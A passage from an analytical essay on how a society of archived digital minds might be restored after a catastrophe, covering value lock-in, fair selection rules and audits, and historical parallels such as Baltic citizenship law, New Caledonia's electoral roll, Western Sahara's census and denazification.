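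MacAskill's concept of lock-in escape velocity is the most useful one here for thinking about a restoration. A government that can hold power for only ten years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40, without ever needing a plan for permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues similarly note that an institution could build up its stability gradually and decide what to preserve along the way.

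Whether this works depends on whether the danger falls from one stage to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and it will eventually fall. If the danger halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government's chance of lasting forever is about 81%. Each stage is twice as long as the last, so even a constant 10% per stage requires the yearly danger to keep halving. MacAskill gives reasons to expect better technology to reduce the danger, but doesn't say how fast.

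Finnveden and colleagues also argue, as does Karnofsky, that an open society has repeated chances to become locked in, while a locked-in society can't easily become open again. If an open society had a 0.1% chance of locking in each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. The argument assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero, as it might if people came to understand the danger and took precautions.

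Hanson disputes the premises in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Firms, cities and nations don't die of old age, yet their values often change a lot. Software is immortal too, and it constantly needs changing. He again doubts that values will stay separate from the rest of a mind, and he is sceptical that one system or organisation will suddenly overtake the others. He thinks even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet competitors from other civilisations in roughly a billion years.

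The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because firms and nations constantly replace their members, while a restored society could run the same people indefinitely. Hanson's point about mixed-up values is stronger, but the plan to consult fresh copies was designed for that case. It can work even if the working minds' values change, as long as the institution keeps obeying the copies it wakes. The plan could fail if experienced officials who had come to disagree with the founders stopped waking the copies, or decided what the copies got to hear.

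MacAskill's book recommended a long period of reflection, protected by institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries, before humanity made any irreversible choices. Hanson also warns about this remedy, guessing that values will converge faster if central bodies gain the power to regulate competition. A restored society would face the same problem if it appointed a powerful guardian to keep the archive open, since the guardian could also close it.

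Reflection might also undo a shift. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions willing to think hard about philosophy could end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started from. If so, two societies revived by opposite factions would eventually agree, and the choice of minds would affect only how long that took. But nobody has shown that this would happen, and the most worrying restorers would be those who refused to reflect.

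### Evidence from people and AI advisers

Nobody can test lock-in over a million years, but researchers have begun to look for smaller versions of it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people learn from an AI system that also learns from them. People tell the system their opinions, and it combines them and passes the result back. Each person treats the result as independent advice, although it partly reflects their own opinion. They become more confident, the system learns from that confidence, and the process repeats.

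In their model, the system gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁ and each person gives the system's opinion a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 people, the group ends up certain of a false answer whenever

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which one round trip through the system multiplies confidence. If it is below 1, the echoed confidence shrinks with each trip, and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. With a hundred people, weights of only a little over 0.1 in each direction are enough to push it above 1.

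For a restored society of 10,000 with one shared adviser, weights a little over 0.01 would be enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to the opinion of a larger group. An adviser that learned from the revived engineers would tell them that most people support B, and they might take this as evidence that B is right. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer, and whether B is right may not be such a question.

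The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents held opinions on a topic from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an authority that had seen all their views. On one topic, opinions that began split into two camps were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. The agents were copies of a small language model instructed to trust the authority, so the simulations show that the mechanism can work but are weak evidence of how strong it would be in people.

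Data from real conversations partly supported the hypothesis. After the release of new GPT versions, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower. In some cases, though, variety increased over time, perhaps because people had learned to use the systems for more things. Something else that changed around the release dates could also explain the drops. Even a definite drop in variety over a few years would be weak evidence about lock-in lasting for centuries.

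### While the archive survives

In one way, a restoration is easier to reverse than any of the changes that lock-in theorists usually discuss. The minds left out still exist, with the opinions they held when they were saved, so nobody has to persuade the engineers to abandon B. If the society revived about 11,000 more minds, chosen at random from storage, B would lose its majority at the next vote. The society revived by opinion, where everyone supports B, would need about 48,000.

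Restoring people from the archive can reverse the shift only as long as the archive survives and its keepers are willing to open it. They may not be willing, since founders who stopped at a size that suits them, as in the club models, have no reason to restore more people. They can leave every file intact and still make their shift last, because the people who would object are not running. For those in storage, never opening the archive has much the same effect as deleting it, except that a later keeper can still decide to open it.

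A shift also becomes harder to reverse from the archive as the running population grows. Suppose the society revived by opinion fills all its new hardware with copies of its own members, who continue to support B. When about 207,000 of them are running, reviving one copy of everyone else in the archive would no longer defeat B. Starting from 10,000, the society would pass that number during its fifth doubling. The engineers, 61% of whom support B, would pass their equivalent threshold of about 907,000 during their seventh. After that, reversing the shift would require several copies of each archived mind or a voting rule that counts lineages, and the running majority would have to agree to either.

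Hanson's argument about the cost of resets adds to the difficulty. A mind stored for 50 years has skills that are 50 years out of date, and employers have less reason to pay for its hardware with each year it stays in storage. A fast-running mind could retrain quickly, but somebody would have to provide the computing time before getting anything in return.

A temporary shift in values would be most likely to become lasting if the same group controlled the archive, the new hardware and the design of new minds, and no outsider could interfere. Resets and AI enforcement would make the shift last longer, but they may be unnecessary. The founders could impose a ten-year moratorium on revivals and defend it by pointing to the shortage of machines. If the hardware doubled every two years, it would double five times in that period.

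Independent copies of the archive would make it harder for a ruling group to make its preferred mix of values permanent. Redundant storage could preserve the group's values for millions of years, but it would preserve its opponents equally well if someone else held a copy. If a single keeper has a 1% chance of destroying the archive each year, the archive has an even chance of being gone within 69 years. If three keepers each have an independent 1% chance and replace any copy that is lost, the yearly chance of losing all three is one in a million. Those chances are not independent if one government can give orders to all three keepers, and a copy on another continent is useful only if its keeper also has machines that can run the minds in it.

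## Whether a restoration can be neutral

A restoration is neutral only relative to a baseline, the population whose mix of values it should reproduce. Archive keepers who want no faction to benefit must therefore choose a baseline first. If the archive has been filling up for decades, they have at least three options: the minds running just before the catastrophe, the minds running at some earlier date, and everyone the archive has ever stored.

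### Three baselines for one archive

The choice of baseline can decide the vote on policy B. In the running example, 40% of the million archived minds support it. Suppose that 300,000 of the million had stopped running years before the fire because they could no longer pay for hardware, and that 70% of these support sharing computing power. The other 700,000 were still running on the last day, and only 27% of them support B. Ten years before the fire, the running population consisted of the 300,000 who later stopped and 100,000 of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

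| Baseline | Minds in it | Support for B | Expected supporters among 10,000 drawn by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on the eve of the fire | 700,000 | 27% | 2,730 |
| Running ten years earlier | 400,000 | 59% | 5,930 |
| Everyone ever archived | 1,000,000 | 40% | 4,010 |

Each of these lotteries would be perfectly fair to the people in it, and B would win one of them comfortably.

Each row has something in its favor. The eve of the fire is the obvious choice, because that is the society the fire destroyed. But restoring it would also preserve the results of whatever happened just before. If a faction had suspended 50,000 opponents the previous week, they would stay suspended. An earlier date would undo that, but it would leave out everyone who has started running since. Including everyone avoids picking a date, but it gives a mind that last ran forty years ago the same claim as one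 that was running on the last day, and it brings back some people who may have wanted to stop. None of the three options includes people who never bought a backup.

### Citizens of 1940

Estonia and Latvia faced a version of this choice when they left the Soviet Union in 1991. The Soviet Union had annexed both in 1940, and many people had since moved there from other parts of the union. In Estonia the share of ethnic non-Estonians rose from around 10% in 1940 to 38.5% in 1989 (Järve and Poleshchuk 2019, *Report on Citizenship Law*). Estonia's new leaders held that they were restoring the pre-war republic, not founding a new state. In February 1992 they brought back the Citizenship Act of 1938, which gave citizenship to anyone who had held it before 16 June 1940 and to their descendants. Nearly everyone else had to apply and pass a language test.

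In March 1991, when all permanent residents could vote in a referendum on independence, Estonia had 1,144,309 eligible voters. Under the restored law it had 689,319. The reference date excluded 454,990 adults, or 40% of the electorate. Järve and Poleshchuk give the second figure for the constitutional referendum of summer 1992, while Park (1995), in *Explaining Estonian Citizenship Policy*, gives it for the parliamentary election that September. Both votes took place under the same law within a few months, so the share excluded would be about the same for either. Every member of the parliament elected that year was an ethnic Estonian.

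Citizenship formally depended on a date rather than on ethnicity. About 80,000 non-Estonians qualified because their families had been citizens before the annexation, and ethnic Estonians who had arrived after 1940 did not qualify automatically. Even so, Park estimates that over 90% of citizens were ethnic Estonians in spring 1994, compared with 61.5% of all residents five years earlier. Reviving minds for their engineering skill had a similar side effect on support for B.

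Park also reports a June 1994 poll that shows how much the date could affect a decision. It asked whether some 10,000 retired Russian soldiers should receive residency permits. Among citizens, 9% thought all of them should and 33% thought none should. Among non-citizens, the figures were 53% and 5%. If the two groups had voted together in the proportions of 1991 and 1992 (60% and 40%), about 27% would have wanted permits for all and 22% permits for none. Permits for all would have become slightly more popular than permits for none, instead of far less popular, without anyone changing their mind. Organisations representing Russians had the support of 18% of non-citizens and 0% of citizens, or about 7% of everyone.

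The Latvian Supreme Council's *Resolution of the Supreme Council*, dated 15 October 1991, recognised as citizens those who had held citizenship on 17 June 1940, the day Soviet troops invaded, along with their descendants. Human Rights Watch's *Violations by the Latvian Department of Citizenship and Immigration* (1993) reports 1,712,864 citizens among 2,606,176 residents, which left 893,312 people, or 34%, without citizenship. The electorate fell from about 1.90 million in the independence vote of March 1991 to about 1.24 million in the parliamentary election of June 1993.

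The resolution also set out terms for naturalisation, including 16 years of residence and a conversational knowledge of Latvian, but the Supreme Council never put them into effect. Human Rights Watch explains that most deputies regarded the Council as a Soviet body with no right to decide who could become a citizen. They left the matter to a new parliament, which only the restored citizens could elect. They did this out of concern for legality, but the result resembled the club models, in which the first people admitted decide who else can join.

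In October 1992 Latvia's Supreme Council added a second reference date. Its decree would have recognised as citizens families who had lived in Latvia before August 1914, fled or been evacuated to Russia during the First World War, and come back only after 1940. Human Rights Watch thought there might be 40,000 such people. The Department of Citizenship and Immigration refused to carry out the decree. A rule for restoration could fail in the same way if the people who run the machines disagree with it.

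Estonia and Latvia had a reason for their date that did not depend on how anyone would vote, because the annexation was illegal and the settlers had arrived under it. But support for the principle seems to have depended on how much it would change. In a 1993 survey cited by Järve and Poleshchuk, 44% of respondents in Estonia and 52% in Latvia wanted to limit citizenship to the pre-war citizens and their descendants, compared with 12% in Lithuania, which had also been annexed but had a much smaller share of minorities. This suggests that a society finds a baseline most convincing when it favours the people who choose it. It doesn't prove that the legal argument was a pretext, since people with more settlers around them also had more to fear.

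The effect has shrunk with time. By September 2019 Estonia had naturalised 162,824 people. In 2018 non-citizens made up 15.6% of its population; a third of them were stateless former Soviet citizens and most of the rest were Russian nationals. The Latvian Foreign Ministry reports that the share of Latvia's residents with the special status of non-citizen fell from almost 30% in 1996 to 8.7% at the start of 2026. But the constitutions, the first parliaments and the naturalisation rules all came before this decline. The argument also continues. Non-citizens in Estonia could vote in local elections throughout this period, but in March 2025 lawmakers took up proposals to end this. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that the version with more support let stateless residents vote one last time that October but barred citizens of countries outside the EU, such as Russia.

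### A frozen electoral roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific with about 270,000 people, uses a cutoff date to keep newcomers from outvoting its indigenous population. Topky's *Na Novej Kaledónii sa konajú voľby* puts the Kanaks, the indigenous people, at about 41% of the population and people of European descent at about 24%. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 promised a restricted roll for provincial elections, which also determine the territory's congress and government. The roll has been frozen since 2007. Boursorama's *Provinciales en Nouvelle-Calédonie* lists the eligible voters as people enrolled before 1998, people who could show ten years' residence by then, and their descendants, so someone who moved from Paris in 1999 still could not vote in these elections in 2026.

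A frozen electoral roll prevents a government from winning a provincial election by encouraging its supporters to move in. Similarly, if only an archive's members could vote, restorers could not outvote them by filling new hardware with copies. The disadvantage of a frozen roll is that it represents the living population less accurately every year.

In 2024 the French parliament moved to admit everyone with more than ten years' residence. Riots broke out in May, killing 14 people and causing more than €2 billion of damage, according to Topky, and the government withdrew the reform. The provincial elections due that year were postponed three times. Politicians reached an accord at Bougival in July 2025, but the FLNKS, the main independence movement, rejected it, and France never wrote the accord into its constitution.

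A smaller change succeeded in the spring of 2026, when Parliament passed a law adding 10,575 people born in the territory to the electoral roll. Decloitre (2026) reports in *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia's electoral roll* that the Council approved the law on 28 May, partly because birth in New Caledonia indicates a long-term connection with it. Parliament refused to add about 1,700 spouses and civil partners of qualified voters. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a member of the French parliament for the FLNKS, objected even to the smaller change, arguing that nobody could alter the roll "without the agreement of the colonised people".

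The final roll for the election of 28 June 2026 had 192,584 names, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026), up from about 169,000 in 2019. The new law accounts for less than half of that increase. The rest is probably mostly children of qualified voters who had turned 18. Causeur's *Loyalistes unis, indépendantistes divisés* estimates that nearly 30,000 French residents are still excluded. That estimate is only a rough guide, because Causeur is an opinion magazine that calls the freeze a democratic scandal, and its figures for the roll don't match the official ones.

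A group of that size could decide a close vote. If the 192,584 were evenly split on some question and three-quarters of another 30,000 voters took one side, that side would win with about 53% (118,792 of 222,584). Nobody has tested how the excluded residents would vote, so this is only an illustration. But both camps can make the same calculation, so neither sees correcting the roll as a technical matter. Restorers who adopt a baseline from a particular date would do well to settle how it will be updated before anyone knows whom each update would help.

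### The census of 1974

In 1988, Morocco and the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, agreed to a United Nations plan to let the people of the territory choose between independence and joining Morocco. According to Human Rights Watch, the baseline for deciding who could vote was a census Spain had conducted in 1974. The two sides then could not agree on who should be included. By 1988, over 100,000 refugees had left for Algeria.

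The UN mission in charge, MINURSO, began identifying voters in August 1994. MINURSO's *History* records that officials identified 147,249 applicants in the first groups and found 84,251 of them (57%) eligible. Three other tribal groupings were so contested that the parties needed a special protocol before anyone could examine their members. Of the 51,220 people from these groupings who came forward, only 2,130 (4%) qualified.

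The first list rejected 62,998 people and drew 79,000 appeals in six weeks, so some appeals must have been repeats or come from people it had not rejected. The parties then disagreed about how to handle the appeals, and the referendum has never taken place.

Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, reports that a Moroccan delegation to Madrid in 1998 wanted between 220,000 and 240,000 voters, while the UN insisted on no more than 100,000. MINURSO found 86,381 people eligible. A list of 220,000 would have added about 133,600 people, who would have made up 61% of the electorate. If they had all wanted to join Morocco, they could have outvoted everyone the UN had accepted, so agreeing on the list would have been almost the same as agreeing on the result.

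The delay also made the census less useful. The reference page *Western Sahara* gives a population of 73,497 in 1974 and 565,581 in 2022. Even if everyone counted in 1974 had still been living there, they would have been 13% of the later population. According to Yabiladi, for years the UN Security Council's resolutions have called for a mutually acceptable political solution without mentioning the census-based plan. An archive's records might avoid some of these disputes, because a snapshot identifies its owner far better than a 1974 census form. But records cannot settle whether a tribe, a firm's AI systems or a lineage of late copies belonged to the society.

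### What each rule protects

Once restorers have a baseline, they need rules for who returns, in how many copies, from which snapshot and in what order. The candidate rules below cover different choices, and none covers all four.

| Rule | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Who returns, and the order if one draw ranks everybody | Copies and snapshots |
| Lottery within groups | Who returns, including members of small groups | Who defines the groups; copies and snapshots |
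| Essential skills first | None of the four; it protects the society's survival | Which skills count, and for how many places |
| Depositors' instructions | Snapshots and copies, as each person wished | Who goes first if too many ask to |
| Latest complete snapshot | Which snapshot | Who, how many and when; what "complete" means |
| One copy each until all have returned | How many copies | The order, and any newly made minds |
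| Votes held in trust for the unrevived | Their influence, if others return first | Who casts the votes, and how |
| A deadline for full restoration | Who returns in the end | Everything decided before the deadline |

If restorers hold a separate lottery for each group, the founders can decide after each one whether to hold another. Restorers could instead shuffle all million names once, publish the list and revive people from the top as hardware becomes available. This fixes the order before the first mind wakes, so the founders don't choose who comes next. They could still stop the revivals, and people with rare views might be far down the list.

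Holding a separate lottery within each group protects minority views. A single lottery would miss about 18 of the 50 minority views in the earlier example, each of which had 100 holders. If each group instead draws 1% of its own members, every view gets exactly one place. A restorer who thinks one person is too few could give each group three places and each restored member a third of a vote, which keeps the group's vote in proportion. On the main question, support for B, the gain is small. If half the archive supported B at 20% and the other half at 60%, drawing from each half separately would reduce the typical error from 0.49 to 0.45 percentage points. However, restorers can only reserve places for groups they know about, and Western Sahara shows how hard people will fight over who belongs to which group.

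**Skills.** A society in ruins needs skilled people to run its cooling systems. Filling all 10,000 places by engineering skill gave B 61% support in the earlier example, but a society might need only 500 engineers. If restorers chose those 500 for skill and drew the other 9,500 by lottery, about 68% of the engineers would support B, because they would be more strongly selected for skill than the top 10,000. Overall support would be about 41.5%. Most of the political effect came from using skill to fill places that didn't require it. Someone would have to enforce a cap on reserved places, because every profession can argue that it is essential.

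Some people would want to be restored from a particular snapshot, or would refuse ever to be copied. Following their instructions seems the most respectful policy, but it can still change the result. Suppose 300,000 of the 598,700 opponents of B ask to wake only when the shortage is over, because they dislike hardship, while all the supporters are willing to wake at once. A lottery among the 700,000 willing minds would produce a society in which 57% support B, even though the restorers had followed everyone's instructions. People might also set conditions strategically, such as returning only if their own side is in the majority.

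If everyone must return from their latest complete snapshot, restorers can't choose the version of a person whose opinions suit them. This rule needs a common cut-off date if a war ended one side's backups earlier than the other's, and an exception for people whose minds were edited against their will shortly before the end. A rule of one copy per person needs to cover new minds too, or the founders could restore everyone once and fill the remaining hardware with systems designed to agree with them. The one-copy rule would also stay in force for a long time. If hardware capacity doubled every two years, growing from room for 10,000 minds to room for a million would take about 13 years, during which the society could not run a second copy of its best surgeon.

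A trustee could vote on behalf of the minds still in storage. If the trustee followed the archive's recorded opinions, B would get 401,300 of a million votes whichever 10,000 minds were running, so restorers would gain nothing by choosing to restore their supporters. But that trustee would hold 99% of the votes, and the records would not cover questions that arose after the fire. A narrower trust could veto only decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files, limiting future admissions or adopting a permanent constitution. A trust like this for Estonia's 454,990 excluded adults might have kept the 1992 constitution provisional until more of them had the vote.

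A deadline for full restoration can be met only if capacity grows as fast as the deadline assumes. Going from 10,000 places to a million within 20 years takes growth of about 26% a year (100^(1/20) = 1.26). Within 50 years it takes about 10%, and within 100 years about 5%. Founders could sincerely promise full restoration in 20 years, achieve growth of only 10% a year, and have about 67,000 places at the deadline. Intermediate targets would reveal the problem earlier and make it easier to tell bad luck from bad faith.

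Combining rules covers more than any single rule does. One published shuffle, a small cap on reserved jobs, the latest snapshot before a common date and one copy of each mind would settle all four choices. A trust and a deadline would limit what the first minds revived could do with their head start. The combination would not settle which baseline to use or stop values from changing after revival.

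### Breeding from a freezer

Zoos have a method for deciding which members of a small population should contribute more, and it sets a different goal from proportional representation. The method relies on kinship. The kinship of two animals is the probability that a gene copy picked at random from one and a copy of the same gene picked from the other come from the same ancestral copy. For full siblings with unrelated parents it is 1/4, for unrelated animals it is 0, and for an animal compared with itself it is 1/2. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with everyone in the population, itself included:

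mean kinship of *i* = (*f*ᵢ₁ + *f*ᵢ₂ + … + *f*ᵢₙ) / *N*

In a group of three siblings and one unrelated animal, each sibling has a mean kinship of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, and the fourth animal has (1/2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. Breeders give the fourth animal priority because it carries ancestry that no other animal in the group has. As they repeat this in each generation, rare ancestry becomes more common, and the population keeps more of its founders' genetic variety. One minus the average mean kinship measures how much of that variety is left.

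The black-footed ferret, a North American predator, shows the method's limits and what an archive can add. Biologists thought the species might be extinct until a colony turned up in Wyoming in 1981, and every ferret in the later breeding programme descended from seven animals. No choice of mates among their descendants could bring back genes that all seven lacked. But in 1988 scientists had frozen cells from Willa, a wild-caught female with no living descendants. The US Fish and Wildlife Service and its partners used those cells to produce a clone, Elizabeth Ann, born in December 2020. She could not breed, but two more clones of Willa were born in 2023, and in 2024 one of them, Antonia, gave birth to kits, two of which survived.

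Willa could become an eighth founder, more than thirty years after her cells were frozen. If seven founders had contributed equally and no genes had been lost since, the average mean kinship would be 1/(2 × 7), or 7.1%. With eight it would be 6.3%. The real gain could be larger, because the existing ferrets have lost genetic variety over the generations and Willa's cells have not.

The cloning of the black-footed ferret Willa was a real restoration from an archive, and the people behind it did not aim for neutrality relative to the living population. They chose Willa because her ancestry was missing from that population. The same choice moved the population closer to the species' genetic make-up before its collapse. The comparison with restoring minds is limited, because the clones inherited Willa's genes but nothing she had learned.

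The formula is simpler for minds if two copies from one lineage have a kinship of 1 and minds from different lineages have a kinship of 0. A mind's mean kinship is then its lineage's share of the population. The average over everybody is the sum of the squared shares, which equals one divided by the effective number of lineages. A restorer who used this method would always give the next place to someone not yet revived, so the method would amount to the rule of one copy each.

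Applying the kinship method to opinions would be a mistake. If 40% of archived minds supported a view, B, and supporters had a kinship of 1 with each other and 0 with opponents, the method would favour supporters, the rarer group, until they made up 50% of the restored society. Restorers who want to keep rare views alive therefore need different rules from those who want to reproduce the old balance of opinion, although either group might call its aim preservation. Reserving a few places for small minorities, with reduced votes for those who fill them, would serve both aims fairly well.

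### Detecting a steered restoration

Another advantage of a lottery over a carefully chosen list is that outsiders can check it. If a lottery draws 10,000 minds from an archive with 40% support for B, the share of supporters among them has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. If an auditor finds 42%, the result is about four standard errors off. An honest lottery would miss by at least that much, in either direction, only about one time in 20,000.

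How much an auditor can notice depends on how many minds have been revived. If the auditor raises the alarm at three standard errors:

| Minds revived by lottery | Standard error | Departure that raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 points | 49 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 1.5 points |

A board of nine would look suspicious only if it were nearly unanimous, and it may have more power than the other 9,991 minds together. The draw for small groups therefore needs to be supervised, because a test of the result will come too late and reveal too little.

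When checking larger groups, an auditor who tests 100 questions at the usual threshold of about two standard errors will get around five false alarms from an honest lottery. Raising the threshold to about 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but then only departures of 1.7 points or more count. The auditor should also combine groups over time. Restorers who knew the limits could favour B by 0.9 points in each group of 10,000 and pass every time. After 20 such groups, the standard error for all 200,000 minds would be about 0.1 points, and the same bias would be nine standard errors from an honest result.

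A significant departure would show that something besides the lottery had affected the list, but not who was responsible or whether anyone intended it. A storage fault that had destroyed one district's files would look much the same.

These tests work only for traits somebody recorded. A restorer who can read snapshots directly could balance the list by age, region, job and declared opinion, and still favor minds that privately dislike conflict or trust authority. Questioning people after revival helps, but by then they have been influencing each other, so an auditor could mistake that influence for selection. Checking the draw itself would be better. Several rival groups could each seal a random number, then open the numbers together and use their sum to shuffle a list published beforehand. If at least one group picked its number honestly and kept it secret until then, nobody could have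 arranged the order. Anyone could repeat the shuffle to check the result. This would prevent anyone from rigging the draw to favor a trait, including traits nobody thought to measure.

Choosing minds at random does not make a restoration neutral if some have been left off the list. In 1993, Human Rights Watch found that about 161,000 people were missing from Latvia's register of residents. Officials said they were Russian soldiers or people directly connected with the Russian military. Even after comparing this figure with the number of troops and allowing generously for their families, Human Rights Watch could not account for around 85,000 people. An auditor could similarly check an archive against receipts that depositors had stored elsewhere. If restorers had secretly removed 1% of the files, checking 500 randomly chosen receipts would have a 99.3% chance of revealing at least one missing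 file (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

**Snapshot dates.** An audit of names cannot detect restorers who revive the right people from convenient snapshots, which gave B 77% in the earlier example. Comparing the revived minds with their owners' latest recorded opinions would help, but the check is much easier if the rules require everyone to return from the latest complete snapshot. Each use of an older snapshot is then an exception that needs a reason, such as a damaged file. Damage should be unrelated to politics, so if restorers made 1,000 exceptions, about 599 should concern opponents of B, with a standard error of about 15.5. If 700 did, the excess would be 6.5 standard errors, and the auditor should ask to see the damaged files.

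A list can also have the right names and dates while one of the minds on it is running 200 times. If those 200 copies were of a supporter of B and a lottery filled the other 9,800 places, support for B would rise to about 41.3%, an increase smaller than the 1.5 points needed for an alarm. The standard error would also be invalid, because it assumes that every mind was drawn separately. With 200 copies in the population, luck alone could typically move the share by about 1.1 points. To detect the copies, the auditor needs a count of running minds by lineage, which requires access to every machine. Power use offers a partial check from outside, because adding 200 undeclared minds to a population of 10,000 would take about 2% more hardware than the list implies.

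The order of revival matters for similar reasons. If everyone eventually returns, the final population will match the archive exactly, even if 60% of the first 1,000 minds supported B and that group wrote the constitution before the rest woke. An auditor who checked that first group separately would find its share of B supporters nearly 13 standard errors from the share expected in an honest draw.

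## Whether minds may be chosen for their values

A fair lottery gives everyone in the archive the same chance of revival, including the people who caused the catastrophe. If 100 of the million archived minds had planned the war that destroyed the data centres, a draw of 10,000 would probably revive at least one of them, and full restoration would revive them all. Few restorers would object to excluding those 100. But supporters of policy B might also think its 598,700 opponents were a danger to the new society, and could exclude them in the same way. Restorers who allow the first exclusion therefore need a reason to forbid the second.

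### Removing people from power

In 1937 the political scientist Karl Loewenstein, who had left Nazi Germany, argued for what he called militant democracy. Fascist parties had used free elections and free speech to gain the power to abolish both, so he thought democracies should restrict such parties before they could win. West Germany's constitution of 1949 lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that try to destroy the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won only 2.2% of the vote in 1953, so what that ban prevented is unclear.

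By then the Western Allies had already tried to remove individual Nazis from German public life. From 1946, about 22,000 members of the revived democratic parties sat on 545 denazification tribunals. *Trying Perpetrators* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2024) reports that the tribunals handled 3,660,648 cases and convicted 931,106 people, about one in four. Defendants could call witnesses and appeal, but they had to prove their own innocence. Most of those convicted were "Fellow Travellers", who typically paid a fine or were demoted.

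*Democracy and Retribution* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2019) used surveys from 1953, 1955 and 1957 to study how the tribunals' punishments affected support for democracy across West German states. The Allies had drawn their occupation zones for military and diplomatic reasons, so differences in punishment between zones did not simply reflect what local people wanted. Support for democracy was weaker where tribunals had imposed more prison and labour-camp sentences, and stronger where they had given more people mild punishments. The researchers think this is because most Germans saw the defendants as fellow Germans who had followed orders, and thought harsh sentences undeserved.

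*Trying Perpetrators* finds that defendants who had faced less fair procedures were less supportive of democracy in 1957 than the general public. Those who had faced fairer procedures did not differ significantly from the public. Punishing more people also seemed to help, perhaps because each defendant felt less singled out.

These results are not firm. In an earlier conference paper, *Lustration and Political Attitudes* (2014), the same two researchers reported that the tougher approach in the American zone, and to a lesser extent in the French zone, had reduced support for nationalist parties and one-party rule but had also lowered turnout. The studies compare only a few states, and the results seem to depend on what the researchers count as tough.

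Denazification may also have influenced people the tribunals never convicted. Millions of Germans had to fill in questionnaires about their past, and *Purging Nazism from German Society* (Dack, 2023) argues that having to deny any support for Nazism helped to discredit it, even when the answers were contrived. However, *Democracy and Retribution* cites a 1949 survey in which only 36% of Germans called Nazism a bad idea. People may have learned what was respectable to say some years before they changed their minds.

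Under lustration, post-communist countries checked officials and candidates for past work with the secret police or high rank in the party, and often barred those with such a past from public jobs. In *The Impact of Lustration on Democratization in Post-Communist Countries*, Horne (2014) found that extensive lustration was associated with levels of democracy about 30% higher across 12 countries. The association was stronger for programmes that forced people out of jobs than for symbolic ones. Horne controlled for economic and political factors, but countries already committed to democracy may have been more willing to adopt lustration.

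The effect on trust was weaker. Countries with more extensive programmes generally gained more political trust, but less than reformers had hoped. Horne (2024), in *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust*, suggests that this was partly because people had informed for the secret police to protect their families, make money or avoid punishment, while reformers assumed that all informers believed in communism. Voters went on electing known informers. Even Lech Wałęsa, who led Poland's opposition and became its president, had an informer file.

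Restorers who sorted an archive by party membership would make the same mistake. A snapshot is better evidence than a police file because it contains the person's reasons as well as her record, but to learn those reasons, restorers would have to wake her and ask, or find a way to read them from the snapshot.

Purges also deprive governments of expertise. Monika Nalepa's *After Authoritarianism* distinguishes purges, which fire open supporters of the old regime, from measures that expose secret collaborators. A review note by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports her conclusion that governments should use exposure widely and purges "sparingly", especially where officials have valuable skills and little loyalty to the old regime.

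None of these measures removed the people concerned from the population. West Germany became a stable democracy with most of its former Nazis still living there, so a society can apparently change its politics without leaving anyone out. But foreign armies occupied the country while it changed, and restorers with no outside power to protect them might reasonably be more nervous.

### Screening for malevolence

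Choosing people for their character may be easier to defend than choosing them for their politics. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) worry about people with very high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism, whom they call malevolent. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If brain emulation becomes possible, they think screening the people scanned will be crucial, particularly the first, because those people could have great power over the new society. They add that competition might lead to malevolence later even if none of the first emulations had it. These traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, so restorers could not expect to avoid them by reviving someone from an earlier snapshot.

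Excluding only the most malevolent minds would hardly affect a society's politics. Suppose malevolence follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure) with opposition to B. Excluding the most malevolent 1% would raise support for B by about 0.3 percentage points. Excluding the top 20% would raise it by about 4 points, so a restorer who wanted to help B would have a motive to define malevolence broadly.

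Screening would also require a good test, and none exists. Current tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever manipulator can cheat. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are those with enough self-control to avoid detection, and they call for research on measures that nobody can fake. Even a good test would flag many harmless people. If 10,000 of the million minds were dangerous, and a test caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 58,500 people, of whom 49,500 (85%) would be harmless.

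Althaus and Baumann raise further objections to their own proposal. A government might label its opponents psychopaths. Tests of this kind also judge people by traits they cannot change instead of by what they have done. With genetic selection, they worry most that a regime might treat all rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and select against them. Restorers could do that much faster. They also call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen war, inequality and extremism "fairly weak", though they still find the link plausible.

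Shulman's advice to select early emulations for benevolence has a similar aim. He fears that unrestrained competition would otherwise produce minds so altered for productivity that earlier generations would see nothing of value in them.

But both proposals are about whom to scan first. An argument strong enough to justify turning someone down for scanning may be much too weak to justify refusing to restore someone, because a person who isn't scanned carries on living, while a person who isn't restored has no other life to return to.

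A society can also reduce the risk without leaving anyone out. Althaus and Baumann note that if it fills its offices by lot, officeholders are exactly as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. That may be better than elections if fierce competition for power favours the ruthless.

### The claims of people in storage

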